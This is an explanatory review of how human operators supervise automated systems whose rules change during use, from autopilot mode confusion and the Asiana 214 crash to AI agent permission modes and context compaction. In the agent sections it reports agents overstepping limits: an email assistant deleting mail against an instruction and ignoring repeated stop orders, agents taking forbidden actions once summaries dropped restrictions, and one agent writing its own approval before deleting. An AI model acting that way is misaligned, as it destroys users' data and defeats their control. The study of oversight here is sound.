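# Training and briefing human operators of AI systems whose rules change during use

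## What does it mean for an AI system's rules to change during use?

Many automated systems have a human operator, who supervises the system and can correct, stop or override it. For example, two pilots supervise an autopilot, and a doctor accepts or rejects diagnoses suggested by an AI program. To supervise a system, an operator needs some understanding of how it works, which psychologists call a mental model. A pilot uses hers to predict what the autopilot will do when she turns a dial, and a doctor uses his to decide which suggested diagnoses need closer checking.

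Problems arise when the system changes but the operator's mental model of it does not. The same input now produces a different result, or the system no longer asks permission for an action that used to require it. Organisations usually respond by giving operators more information, through a training course well in advance, a briefing before the task or a checklist during it. Much of the evidence on whether this helps comes from aviation, where researchers have studied the problem since the early 1990s.

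### An autopilot that would not level off

A mode is a state in which a particular set of rules determines how the system behaves. For example, a car's accelerator moves the car forwards in drive but backwards in reverse. A mode change is a switch from one set of rules to another.

Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, works through a harder case, the vertical controls of an autopilot on one of the most widely used airliners. The pilot has buttons for three modes. Hold Altitude keeps the aircraft level. Change Level takes it to the altitude dialled into a window on the panel. Vertical Speed makes it climb or descend at a chosen rate, and the altitude in the window limits it only if the aircraft is moving towards that altitude. In this mode, an aircraft climbing through 20,000 feet will level off at 27,000 if the window is set to 27,000, but will keep climbing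 if it is set to 15,000.

A fourth mode, Capture, has no button. The autopilot enters it automatically shortly before the aircraft reaches its altitude limit, to ease the climb into level flight. Suppose the aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute towards 27,000 feet and the autopilot switches to Capture at 25,000. At 26,000 feet, an air traffic controller assigns a new altitude and the pilot dials it in. What the autopilot does next depends on the new altitude.

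| New altitude in the window | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 feet | Climbs on and levels off at 27,500 |
| 26,500 feet | Climbs on and levels off at 26,500 |
| 25,500 feet | Reverses, descends and levels off at 25,500 |
| 24,500 feet | Climbs without any limit |

When the autopilot enters Capture mode, it stores the aircraft's altitude at that moment, here 25,000 feet, but doesn't show the stored value to the pilot. It compares any new altitude setting with this value, not with the aircraft's present altitude. If the new setting is above 25,000 feet, it becomes the target, even if the aircraft has to descend to reach it. If the new setting is below 25,000 feet, the autopilot returns to Vertical Speed mode and the aircraft keeps climbing with nothing to stop it.

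An airline crew ran into this in 1989. They had just passed 26,500 feet on a climb to 27,000 when the controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute, too gently for either pilot to notice, and no altitude warning sounded. They found out at 28,500 feet, when the controller asked for their altitude.

Nothing on the aircraft had broken. Researchers call this an automation surprise, meaning that the system works as built but does something the operator did not expect. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator acts on a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in. Pilots have little to help them guess the rule. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe observe in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* that altitude capture has no counterpart in manual flight, and only about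 half of the pilots they surveyed could explain a case like this one.

The official explanation did not help much either. Rushby built a simplified model of the autopilot and had a program search it for situations in which the aircraft's behaviour differs from what a pilot expects. A pilot who believes that Capture always steers for the altitude in the window gets the 24,500 case wrong. The training manual teaches that turning the dial during Capture returns the autopilot to Vertical Speed mode. A pilot who believes this and applies the usual Vertical Speed rules gets the 25,500 case wrong, because she expects an endless climb but the aircraft descends. No compromise between the two beliefs removes the surprises, because the outcome depends on a stored altitude that no display shows. A pilot could read the altimeter at the moment Capture comes on and remember the altitude, but Rushby considers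 this feasible only in theory.

### How mode awareness became a subject

The idea that modes lead to mistakes is older than these autopilots. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, start from the psychologist Donald Norman's advice to anyone who wants people to make more errors, which was to "change the rules" so that something works one way in one mode and another way in another. The early research dealt mostly with devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user pressed a key. Newer airliners had flight computers that could fly from take-off to landing and change modes along the way without a pilot's command, so a pilot could go wrong by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods argued that the old concept of mode error no longer covered the problem, and that pilots needed mode awareness, which means knowing which mode the system is in and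 what it will do next. They collected accounts of surprises from airline pilots, watched other pilots retrain for the new aircraft, and put twenty airline pilots through a simulated flight full of awkward mode changes.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a team of specialists after an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, killing 264 people. The crew's control inputs had been opposing the autopilot's. The team's report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), covered Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker airliners and recorded concern about mode awareness for every one of them. The team found that crews tended to discover unexpected behaviour from the movement of the aircraft, although the information was already on the displays. It also concluded that there were too many modes. None of the airlines that commented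 on this used all of them, although each mode had been included because some airline wanted it.

### Who makes the change, and who hears of it

Operators make many mode changes themselves, usually by pressing a button, but they can also change modes without knowing it. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner crash at Bangalore in which the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because the autopilot was therefore already in its capture phase, the selection started a mode called Open Descent, which cuts the engines to idle and ignores any altitude limits already in the computer. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact. On Rushby's autopilot, a similar turn of the dial causes an unlimited climb.

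Other changes come from the system itself, such as when it reaches a target, as in altitude capture, or when a protective function activates. In September 1994, an Airbus A310 near Paris-Orly airport exceeded the speed limit for its flap setting, the automation changed mode in response, and the aircraft then stalled. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as email or files, can also cause a change by losing a user's instruction partway through.

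People outside the session make the other rule changes, and with AI products this is mostly the vendor. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) explains that to tell users what has changed, a developer would have to test the new model on every kind of work customers do with it. This is expensive and often impractical, so updates arrive silently or with a vague note, and users go on working from outdated assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, Tesla released a new test version of its driver-assistance software in September 2023. One driver's car swerved towards the median at high speed on a highway, others reported similar events, and nobody was sure what the update had altered. A milder version of this problem arises when several people share a system, because one of them can change it without another's consent.

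A silent change is a change in rules or reliability that the system does not announce. Some announced changes are almost silent, because the announcement is easy to miss. On some Boeing aircraft, the autopilot gives up its programmed descent path when the speed drifts too far, and will then probably miss the next altitude restriction. The crew's only notice is that the letters VNAV PTH on a display change to VNAV SPD. The FAA team pointed out that pilots are often not looking at that display when the autopilot is on. Some in the industry had proposed removing the labels for short-lived modes such as altitude capture, since pilots cannot select them and do not need to act on them. The team disagreed, because a crew has to know about any state in which the aircraft may respond differently to their inputs. The 1989 incident suggests that the team was right, and also that a label alone is not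 enough.

### Reliance and the ways it goes wrong

Reliance means acting on a system's output, or leaving it to act, instead of checking or doing the task oneself. For example, a pharmacist whose software screens prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations relies on it whenever she hands over a medicine because no warning came up. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. An operator can trust a system and still not use it, for instance because she doesn't have time to switch it on.

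Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's reliability. If software catches nine in ten dangerous drug combinations, a pharmacist who expects it to catch about nine has well-calibrated trust, while one who expects it to catch all ten trusts it too much.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. After a quiet year, the pharmacist no longer reads through the prescriptions of patients on eight drugs, although the software is weakest for these patients. Automation bias means relying on the system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when she reads the software's recommendation and never opens the patient's record. This leads to two kinds of mistake: omission errors, where the software misses a dangerous combination and so she misses it too, and commission errors, where the software wrongly recommends a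 substitute and she dispenses it despite an allergy listed in the record.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, attributes both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the attention needed to check the automation. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion concerns imperfect decision aids, though, and it is less clear that it applies to rule changes, because a briefing can tell operators plainly what has changed.

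### Rules and reliability

A change of rules alters what a system does with a given input, which is different from a change in how often the result is right. The autopilot of 1989 followed its logic exactly and still surprised its crew. The pharmacist's software could begin to miss more combinations because new drugs had come on the market, even if no one had changed its rules.

Few experiments change a system's rules mid-session and then compare trained operators with untrained ones. Experiments on reliability are much more common, probably because they are easy to run. They are somewhat relevant to rule changes because both place similar demands on the operator, who must now check something she was right to leave alone and that may look no different. Rules and reliability also tend to change together in AI products. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes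 the user's mental model of an AI adviser as a function, *m: x → {T, F}*, that marks each input *x* as one the user trusts the AI to get right or one she does not. She learns this function over many interactions. Suppose an old version handled clear photographs well and blurred ones badly, and an update is much better on blurred photographs and slightly worse on clear ones. Overall accuracy has gone up, but the user still checks only the blurred photographs and misses the new mistakes.

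The analogy is limited because an operator can know a rule for certain but can only estimate reliability from a run of right and wrong results. Lee and See draw a related distinction between functional specificity, where trust differs between a system's functions and modes, and temporal specificity, where trust follows changes in the system's performance over time. An operator whose autopilot has just entered Capture mainly needs functional specificity, and one whose software is getting worse mainly needs temporal specificity. Experiments on reliability are therefore reasonable evidence about whether people notice a change and rely on the system less, but much weaker evidence about whether they can learn what a new mode means.

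### Four steps after a change

To cope with a change, an operator has to notice it, know what it means, predict what the system will do next, and act. The twenty pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study had trouble at each step.

- **Notice.** During the final approach the radio beam that guides the descent failed. Many pilots had difficulty detecting this at all.
- **Know what it means.** When they had to abort a take-off, 65 per cent did not realise that the automatic throttle was still in control of the engines.
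- **Predict.** Only five of the twenty knew when to expect the indication that the mode for abandoning a landing had become available.
- **Act.** A controller told them to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to do it, and fourteen also believed in at least one way that was inappropriate and could have delayed them.

A briefing is meant mainly to teach operators what a change means, and it may also make them more likely to notice one. Its weakness is that people can fail to use what they know. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge inert. When researchers questioned pilots after the aborted take-off, 15 per cent of those who had misjudged the throttle could describe the settings correctly.

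A checklist is meant to help operators notice a mode change, by having them look at the mode display at a fixed moment, and respond to it, by prescribing what to do. An operator who follows it can take the right action without understanding the change. Only four of the twenty pilots managed the automation entirely correctly in the aborted take-off, and one of them said he had just been trying to follow standard procedure.

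A training course aims to teach operators to recognize the system's current rules, predict its behavior and, with enough practice, act correctly. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes a web-based program that teaches pilots to read the autopilot's current goal from the displays and choose the input that carries out their intention. Pilots have to learn the inputs mode by mode because the controls have no label showing when their function has changed. Turning the vertical speed wheel normally makes the autopilot fly to the assigned altitude at the chosen rate, but during altitude capture the same turn cancels the capture and sends the aircraft away from that altitude.

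## How do the rules of AI agents change in the middle of a session?

An AI agent has rules about which actions it may take alone and which it must ask about first. Some of these rules are product settings that work much like an autopilot's modes. Others are instructions the user typed at the start, such as "show me the draft before you send anything". Both kinds can change while the agent is working, and some changes are much more visible to the user than others.

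### Switching permission modes

A permission mode determines what an agent can do without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists six modes for Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software.

| Mode | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network |
| Accept edits | Edits files in the project folder without asking, and also moves and deletes them |
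| Plan | Reads files and proposes changes, but normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Runs most actions without asking, while a second AI model reviews them and blocks risky ones |
| Don't ask | Refuses any action it would otherwise ask about |
| Bypass permissions | Runs almost everything without asking and without review |

The user presses Shift+Tab to switch between the main modes, and a status bar shows the current one. These changes are easier to see than most, but the labels can still mislead. A user in "accept edits" may not expect the agent to delete files, and "don't ask" sounds permissive although it is strict.

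The effect of Shift+Tab also depends on the state of the session, as the altitude dial's did in Rushby's example. While the agent is working on a plan, Shift+Tab takes the session out of plan mode. Once the approval question is on the screen, Shift+Tab approves the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who wants to leave plan mode without approving the plan has to press Escape first.

Users can also change mode as a side effect of answering a question. When Claude Code asks to run a command, it may offer an answer that both approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. A user who is thinking about the command could easily pay little attention to the switch.

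Default settings can change too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers had to turn auto mode on when it launched. Terminal sessions now start in it unless the user or her organisation has chosen another mode. Claude Code shows a notice once, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode by default. A developer who misses it has to work out from the status bar, or from the lack of permission prompts, that the agent no longer waits for her approval.

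The system makes some changes by itself. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when she approves the action, so her approval also stops Claude Code from asking her about the others. Entering auto mode also suspends some of the user's own rules, such as a blanket permission to run any command, and leaving it restores them.

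Administrators can also change the mode. If a company turns auto mode off, a running session leaves it and displays a message. In earlier versions, the session stayed in auto mode until it ended, even though the company had turned it off.

Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to choose between a default mode that often asked for approval and a full-access mode that never did (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Auto-review sends the requests to a second AI agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits on what Codex can reach stay the same. But the user no longer sees the requests that the reviewer approves, which were one way of following what the agent was doing. If the reviewer refuses a request, Codex has to find a safer way or stop and ask the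 user, so a question that reaches her may mean that something has already gone wrong.

### Watch mode

In the modes above, the user mostly decides how closely to supervise, but OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which used a web browser on the user's behalf, could require supervision. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 agent products, describes its "watch mode". On sites with sensitive information, such as a bank or an email account, the user had to supervise directly and the agent stopped taking its regular screenshots. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported that the agent paused if the user became inactive. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work.

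A mode that stops when nobody is there is easy to notice. But Feng and colleagues point out that a user can be present without paying attention, like a driver who keeps his hands on the wheel of a self-driving Tesla while thinking about something else.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what people notice in this role. They built web tasks around sixteen kinds of dark pattern, which are designs that manipulate users into a choice, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Some participants did the tasks themselves, and others supervised an agent they could interrupt or overrule at any time.

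Supervisors avoided more of the traps than people working alone. Harmful default settings were avoided by 80 per cent of supervisors and 33 per cent of people working alone. For questions with misleading wording, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent. Tang and colleagues say that supervision helped in fourteen of the sixteen tasks, but their results show an improvement in ten. In four others, everybody avoided the trap with or without an agent, and in the remaining two, the supervisors did worse than people working alone.

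The supervisors were cautious, and their method was fairly crude. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so they avoided traps they had not recognised. They reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns than people working alone, because their attention followed the agent. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and two looked only at the browser tab it had opened. Thirteen had to guess why it had made its choices.

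No rules changed during these tasks, so the study is only indirect evidence about mode changes. It does suggest that a supervisor will catch an agent that visibly does something odd, but is much less likely to catch a change that has not yet affected what the agent does.

### When an agent loses an instruction

A standing instruction is a rule that a user gives an agent for the whole session, such as "ask before deleting". The agent follows it only while it is in the text that the underlying model reads. That text has a maximum length, and a long task can fill it with emails, files and the results of earlier steps. Many products then use context compaction, which replaces the record of the session with a much shorter summary. If the summary leaves out the instruction, the agent continues the task without it.

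On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, a Meta director of AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), described such a case on X. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting her email. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked it what it was doing, told it not to, told it to stop, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshot of the conversation.

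Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her explanation is plausible, but it is her own account, and compaction does not explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop that she sent after the deletions had begun. Her earlier practice probably made matters worse, because it gave her a reason to trust the instruction without ever triggering compaction. Like the airline crews in the FAA's report, she learned of the change from what the system did.

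In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation with a simulated inbox of 460 emails. They told an agent to go through all of it and suggest deletions, but added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The agent's deletion tool required no confirmation, so the instruction was the only safeguard. Once the session record passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the system compacted it. A script then told the agent to keep going but never authorised a deletion.

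The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and the summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those. When the script restated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

These 100 sessions were not independent, because the researchers made twenty summaries and continued each one five times, with slightly different wording such as "Continue" or "Go on". The instruction survived in 25 sessions, so only five of the twenty summaries can have kept it. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 per cent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent). The exact rates come from one fairly old model with one way of summarising, but the difference between them supports Yue's explanation.

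The restated instruction may have worked imperfectly because the rest of the summary conflicted with it. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails.

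### How often instructions survive, and what happens when they do

After the inbox experiment, which used a single instruction, Wang and colleagues inserted fifteen others into long records, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them, and checked which ones remained after compaction. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model tested, did best, but its rate ranged from 6.7 to 98 per cent depending on the kind of session. The researchers also collected 126 instructions that software developers had written in real requests, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them.

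In these tests, the summaries reduced records of about 100,000 tokens to roughly 350 to 860 tokens. The prompts that produce them call for the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, so an instruction about what *not* to do is easy to leave out.

Users can do a little to help their instructions survive compaction. With one summariser, an instruction survived 36 per cent of the time if it came at the start of the record, 57 per cent in the middle and 80 per cent in the last message before compaction. Calling it "an important constraint" also helped, raising survival from 9 to 22 per cent with another summariser. A user could therefore learn to repeat her standing instructions late in a long session, although she would have to guess when compaction was coming. A technical change worked much better. When a small separate model collected the user's standing instructions and attached them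 to each summary, more than 90 per cent survived.

Losing an instruction does harm only if the agent then does what the instruction prohibited. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *The Missing Boundary* by controlling what the summary contained. They gave five AI models simulated office and technical tasks, such as preparing to restore an earlier version of a company's software while waiting for a manager's approval. Each task had a permitted way to finish and a tempting action that the agent was not authorized to take.

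In four tasks used to test compaction, agents never took the forbidden action when they had the full record or a summary that kept the restrictions. When the summary kept the goal but omitted the restrictions, they took it in 87 per cent of runs. Compaction was therefore harmful in these tasks only when it removed the restrictions.

The 87 per cent figure does not measure how often real summaries lose restrictions, because the researchers omitted them deliberately. They also chose tasks on which agents had already proved likely to go wrong. Keeping the restrictions does not always prevent violations either. In an earlier experiment with six other tasks, agents that could see the restrictions still broke them 9 per cent of the time when they had the opportunity.

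In Anthropic's auto mode, if a user writes "don't push", the reviewing model will block the agent from uploading its changes. The reviewing model re-reads the conversation before each decision to find such instructions, and Anthropic warns that they can be lost during compaction, when earlier messages are summarized to save space. The company recommends a formal rule in the settings for anything that needs a guarantee.

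### Changes made by the vendor

A vendor can replace the model behind an agent or rewrite the hidden instructions that the model receives. Mohanty, Lim and Luther describe silent updates of this kind, but published accounts of a vendor making one partway through a session seem to be scarce. The nearest documented case concerns the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. This is normally Claude Sonnet 5, but Anthropic states that Claude Code substitutes another model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. The label "auto mode on" does not show the user which model is reviewing.

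Some users never knew which model they were using. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) used an agent that another team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model. Researchers have also tested whether people notice when a model changes.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Most permission systems depend on the user reading the prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skim them and 21 per cent approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions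 at first, but stopped caring because the requests were so similar.

These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues think the real share who have become less careful is probably higher. Still, more than three quarters said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they look harder at unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it depends on recognising an unusual request, and after a change of rules such a request may look ordinary or may not appear at all.

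There is less data on behaviour. The paper cites a figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts, but this alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests may well deserve approval. The paper also summarises a study by Yan that offers better evidence, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Yan compared having people approve each action, having an AI model review each action, and having people write rules in advance. The advance rules blocked the fewest actions that went beyond the agent's authority. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", so they were still prompted for those decisions, and a person explicitly approved most of the unauthorised actions that went through.

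Operators watch the agent work less often than they answer its prompts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, twelve of them from the authors' own company, about how they oversee coding agents. The developers put their effort into writing instructions and lists of forbidden actions and agreeing on a plan with the agent before it started, and into reviewing the code after it finished. Few followed the agent while it ran, and those who did mostly glanced at its log, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

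This is a reasonable way to supervise code, since a developer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it, but an agent that sends or deletes email has already acted by the time anyone looks. It is also a poor way to notice a lost instruction, because developers relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or a long conversation. One had observed that after half an hour or an hour the agent "starts doing random things", including things he had not asked for. Another found that correcting an agent midway failed to get it back on track, so the usual remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

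## Do operators notice a change that nobody announces?

Developers who supervise coding agents usually learn of a change from something the agent does. Airline pilots have a display that names the autopilot's current modes, and watching it is part of their job. On some Boeing aircraft, a green box also appears briefly around a mode label when it changes. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes a report in which Boeing researchers say that pilots still miss 30 to 40 per cent of these highlighted changes.

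### Where pilots look

Pilots may miss a mode change because they don't look at the mode display often enough, or because they don't know the system well enough to expect the change and understand what it means. These two likely explanations call for different training. Researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois ran a simulator study to find out which is right. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up, but was written when the team had only just begun to analyse the data.

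Twenty airline pilots took part, ten captains and ten first officers, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400 at work. Each made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator, using real airline checklists and procedures, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Controllers changed the runway, took the aircraft off its programmed route and altered its cruising altitude, and the pilot had to set up the right modes again. The researchers themselves changed a mode label on the display three times to see whether the pilot would notice. Near the end, the indicator that guides the final descent disappeared from the display. After the flight, the pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

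The team's results, published in 2007, supported both explanations. Pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had come on, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself. Sometimes they saw a label but did not think through what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these lapses partly to displays that show too little about what the automation is doing and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of complicated modes.

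Eye movements alone can't show whether an operator has noticed a change. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that a pilot can look straight at an indication without understanding it, and can also be aware of something she has not looked at.

Looking mainly at speed and altitude is reasonable, because a flight's safety depends on them and they will eventually show the effect of any mode change that matters. But the pilot finds out late, and close to the ground she may have only seconds to respond.

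### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, describes a mode change that all three pilots in the cockpit missed.

A captain still training on the 777 was flying. An instructor on his first flight in that role sat beside him, and a relief first officer watched from a third seat. The radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service, and the trainee had never landed a real 777 without it. The aircraft was too high, so he wanted to descend faster.

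The trainee had just set the altitude window to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. Less than a minute later, apparently forgetting this, he selected a mode called Flight Level Change, expecting it to cut the engine power and steepen the descent. This mode flies to the altitude in the window, and the aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, which leaves the throttles where they are. From then on, neither the crew nor the automation was controlling the speed.

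The display showed the change for ten seconds. The trainee had not said his selection of Flight Level Change aloud, although the airline's procedures required it, and the instructor was busy setting the flaps. As the aircraft slowed, its speed happened to pass through the correct 137 knots at 500 feet, the height at which crews judge whether an approach is stable, according to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014). A pilot who checked the speed then would have found nothing wrong with it. By the time the instructor called out the speed and added power, the aircraft was about 90 feet up and could no longer climb away.

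The trainee thought the autothrottle was "always working" and would activate automatically if the speed became dangerously low, which it can do in some modes but not in HOLD. Two of the investigators later wrote in AeroSafety World that people look where they expect to find something, so the crew had little reason to check the speed when they believed the autothrottle was controlling it. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was too low, and the trainee took at least 24. A ground instructor at the airline told the investigators that the trainee was among the students warned about the HOLD exception. If that is right, the warning did not help him when he needed it.

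The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. Each pilot has a flight director, which shows steering guidance on the display. If the autopilot and both flight directors are off at the same time, the autothrottle goes back to holding the chosen speed. Asiana crews had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), this crew did not follow the habit exactly, and the two flight directors were never off together.

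One crash can't show how often pilots miss such a change. This crew was also tired and overloaded, and the NTSB's list of causes includes the badly managed descent and the late decision to abandon the landing. Still, the investigators called the missed label "not surprising", because research had shown that pilots often miss mode changes, especially unexpected ones. *Identifying Black Swans* (2009) notes that people in general respond more slowly to less probable events. When an automatic speed control almost always works, its rare exceptions are therefore harder to catch.

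### A system that gets slightly worse

A mode change is at least labeled on a display, but when a system becomes less reliable, often the only sign is a few more mistakes than before. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large such a decline has to be before people report it.

One study reanalysed an experiment in which sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated system. Each person worked through twelve scenarios, which began with a practice phase, usually of 60 trials, in which the system was right either 75 or 90 per cent of the time. In the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. The participants checked each result and, with only these checks to go on, pressed a "Failure" button when they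 first judged that the system had become worse than in practice.

The researchers fitted a logistic model, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Here it gives the probability *P* that a participant has pressed the button by a certain trial:

*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bL)))*

*L* is the loss of reliability in percentage points, *a* reflects how readily people press the button when nothing has changed, and *b* reflects how much each lost point adds. Both *a* and *b* depend on the starting reliability and on how many trials have passed.

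For a system that starts at 90 per cent and loses 5 points, *a* is −3.931 and *b* is 0.407 after 40 trials, so *a + bL* is −3.931 + 0.407 × 5 = −1.896, and *P* is 0.13. After 100 trials, *a* is −2.359 and *b* is 0.514, so *a + bL* is 0.211 and *P* is 0.55. About one participant in eight would therefore have reported the decline by trial 40, and a little over half by trial 100. The same calculation gives *P* for the other cases.

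| Loss of reliability | Starts at 75%, by trial 40 | Starts at 75%, by trial 100 | Starts at 90%, by trial 40 | Starts at 90%, by trial 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 31% | 2% | 9% |
| 5 points | 21% | 68% | 13% | 55% |
| 10 points | 49% | 91% | 53% | 94% |

People eventually noticed a 10-point loss, but only after many trials. They also reported declines that had not happened. By trial 100, 31 per cent would have falsely reported a decline in an unchanged system that started at 75 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for one that started at 90 per cent.

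Inattention partly explains the slow detection, but the task is also statistically hard. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time makes about four mistakes in 40 trials, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time makes about six. Chance alone often moves such a count by two in either direction, so even a participant who counted perfectly could not be sure that accuracy had changed. Over 100 trials the expected counts are about ten and fifteen, which are easier to tell apart.

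Tan and colleagues summarise the results as detection thresholds, meaning the losses at which half of the participants would have reported a failure by a given trial. Setting *P* to one half gives *L = −a/b*. After 100 trials, the threshold is 2.359 / 0.514, or 4.6 points, for a system that starts at 90 per cent, and 2.5 points for one that starts at 75. They conclude that a good record makes people more likely to dismiss early mistakes as random.

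This is plausible, but a lower threshold does not mean that people were better at detecting the decline. With the less reliable system, nearly a third of participants pressed the button when nothing had happened, so a small loss was enough to raise that share to half. The thresholds for early trials are also doubtful. After 20 trials they are 18 and 16 points, although no participant faced a loss of more than 10.

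These figures describe a typical participant, but individuals varied a great deal. The model adjusts *a* up or down for each person, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A person one standard deviation above the average has an 89 per cent chance of reporting the 5-point loss from 90 per cent by trial 100, and a person one standard deviation below has a 16 per cent chance. But if the system has not changed, the first person still has a 39 per cent chance of reporting a decline, and the second about 1 per cent. The model assumes that everyone responds equally strongly to each lost point, so it can't show whether some people are better at telling a worse system from an unchanged one.

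The experiment also made the decline easier to notice, because participants knew that one was possible, checked every result, and had just seen normal performance. A pharmacist who has stopped reading through most prescriptions would see fewer of the mistakes and would presumably take longer to notice a decline.

### A different AI model behind the same screen

Mohanty and colleagues tested whether people notice when an AI model is replaced altogether, using a website for identifying people in photographs from the American Civil War. They ran the site on two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. At the same settings, the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches per photograph and the new one returned 20. The new model also ranked the correct matches much higher.

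Each of 252 people did eight rounds of searching, and the website picked one of the models at random for each round. From the second round on, the participants had to decide whether the model was the same as in the round before. They were right in 48.87 per cent of the 1,764 comparisons, about the same as tossing a coin.

When the model had changed, participants said so 56.98 per cent of the time. This sounds like a modest success, but they also reported a change in 61.62 per cent of the cases where the model was the same. Psychologists combine two such figures in a measure called *d'* (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates a person's ability to tell two situations apart from her general tendency to say yes:

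*d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)*

Hits are the proportion of real changes that people report, and false alarms are the proportion of unchanged cases in which they report a change. The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Someone who reports 69 per cent of real changes and gives false alarms in 31 per cent of unchanged cases has a *d'* of about 1. Someone who guesses has a *d'* of 0, however often she reports a change.

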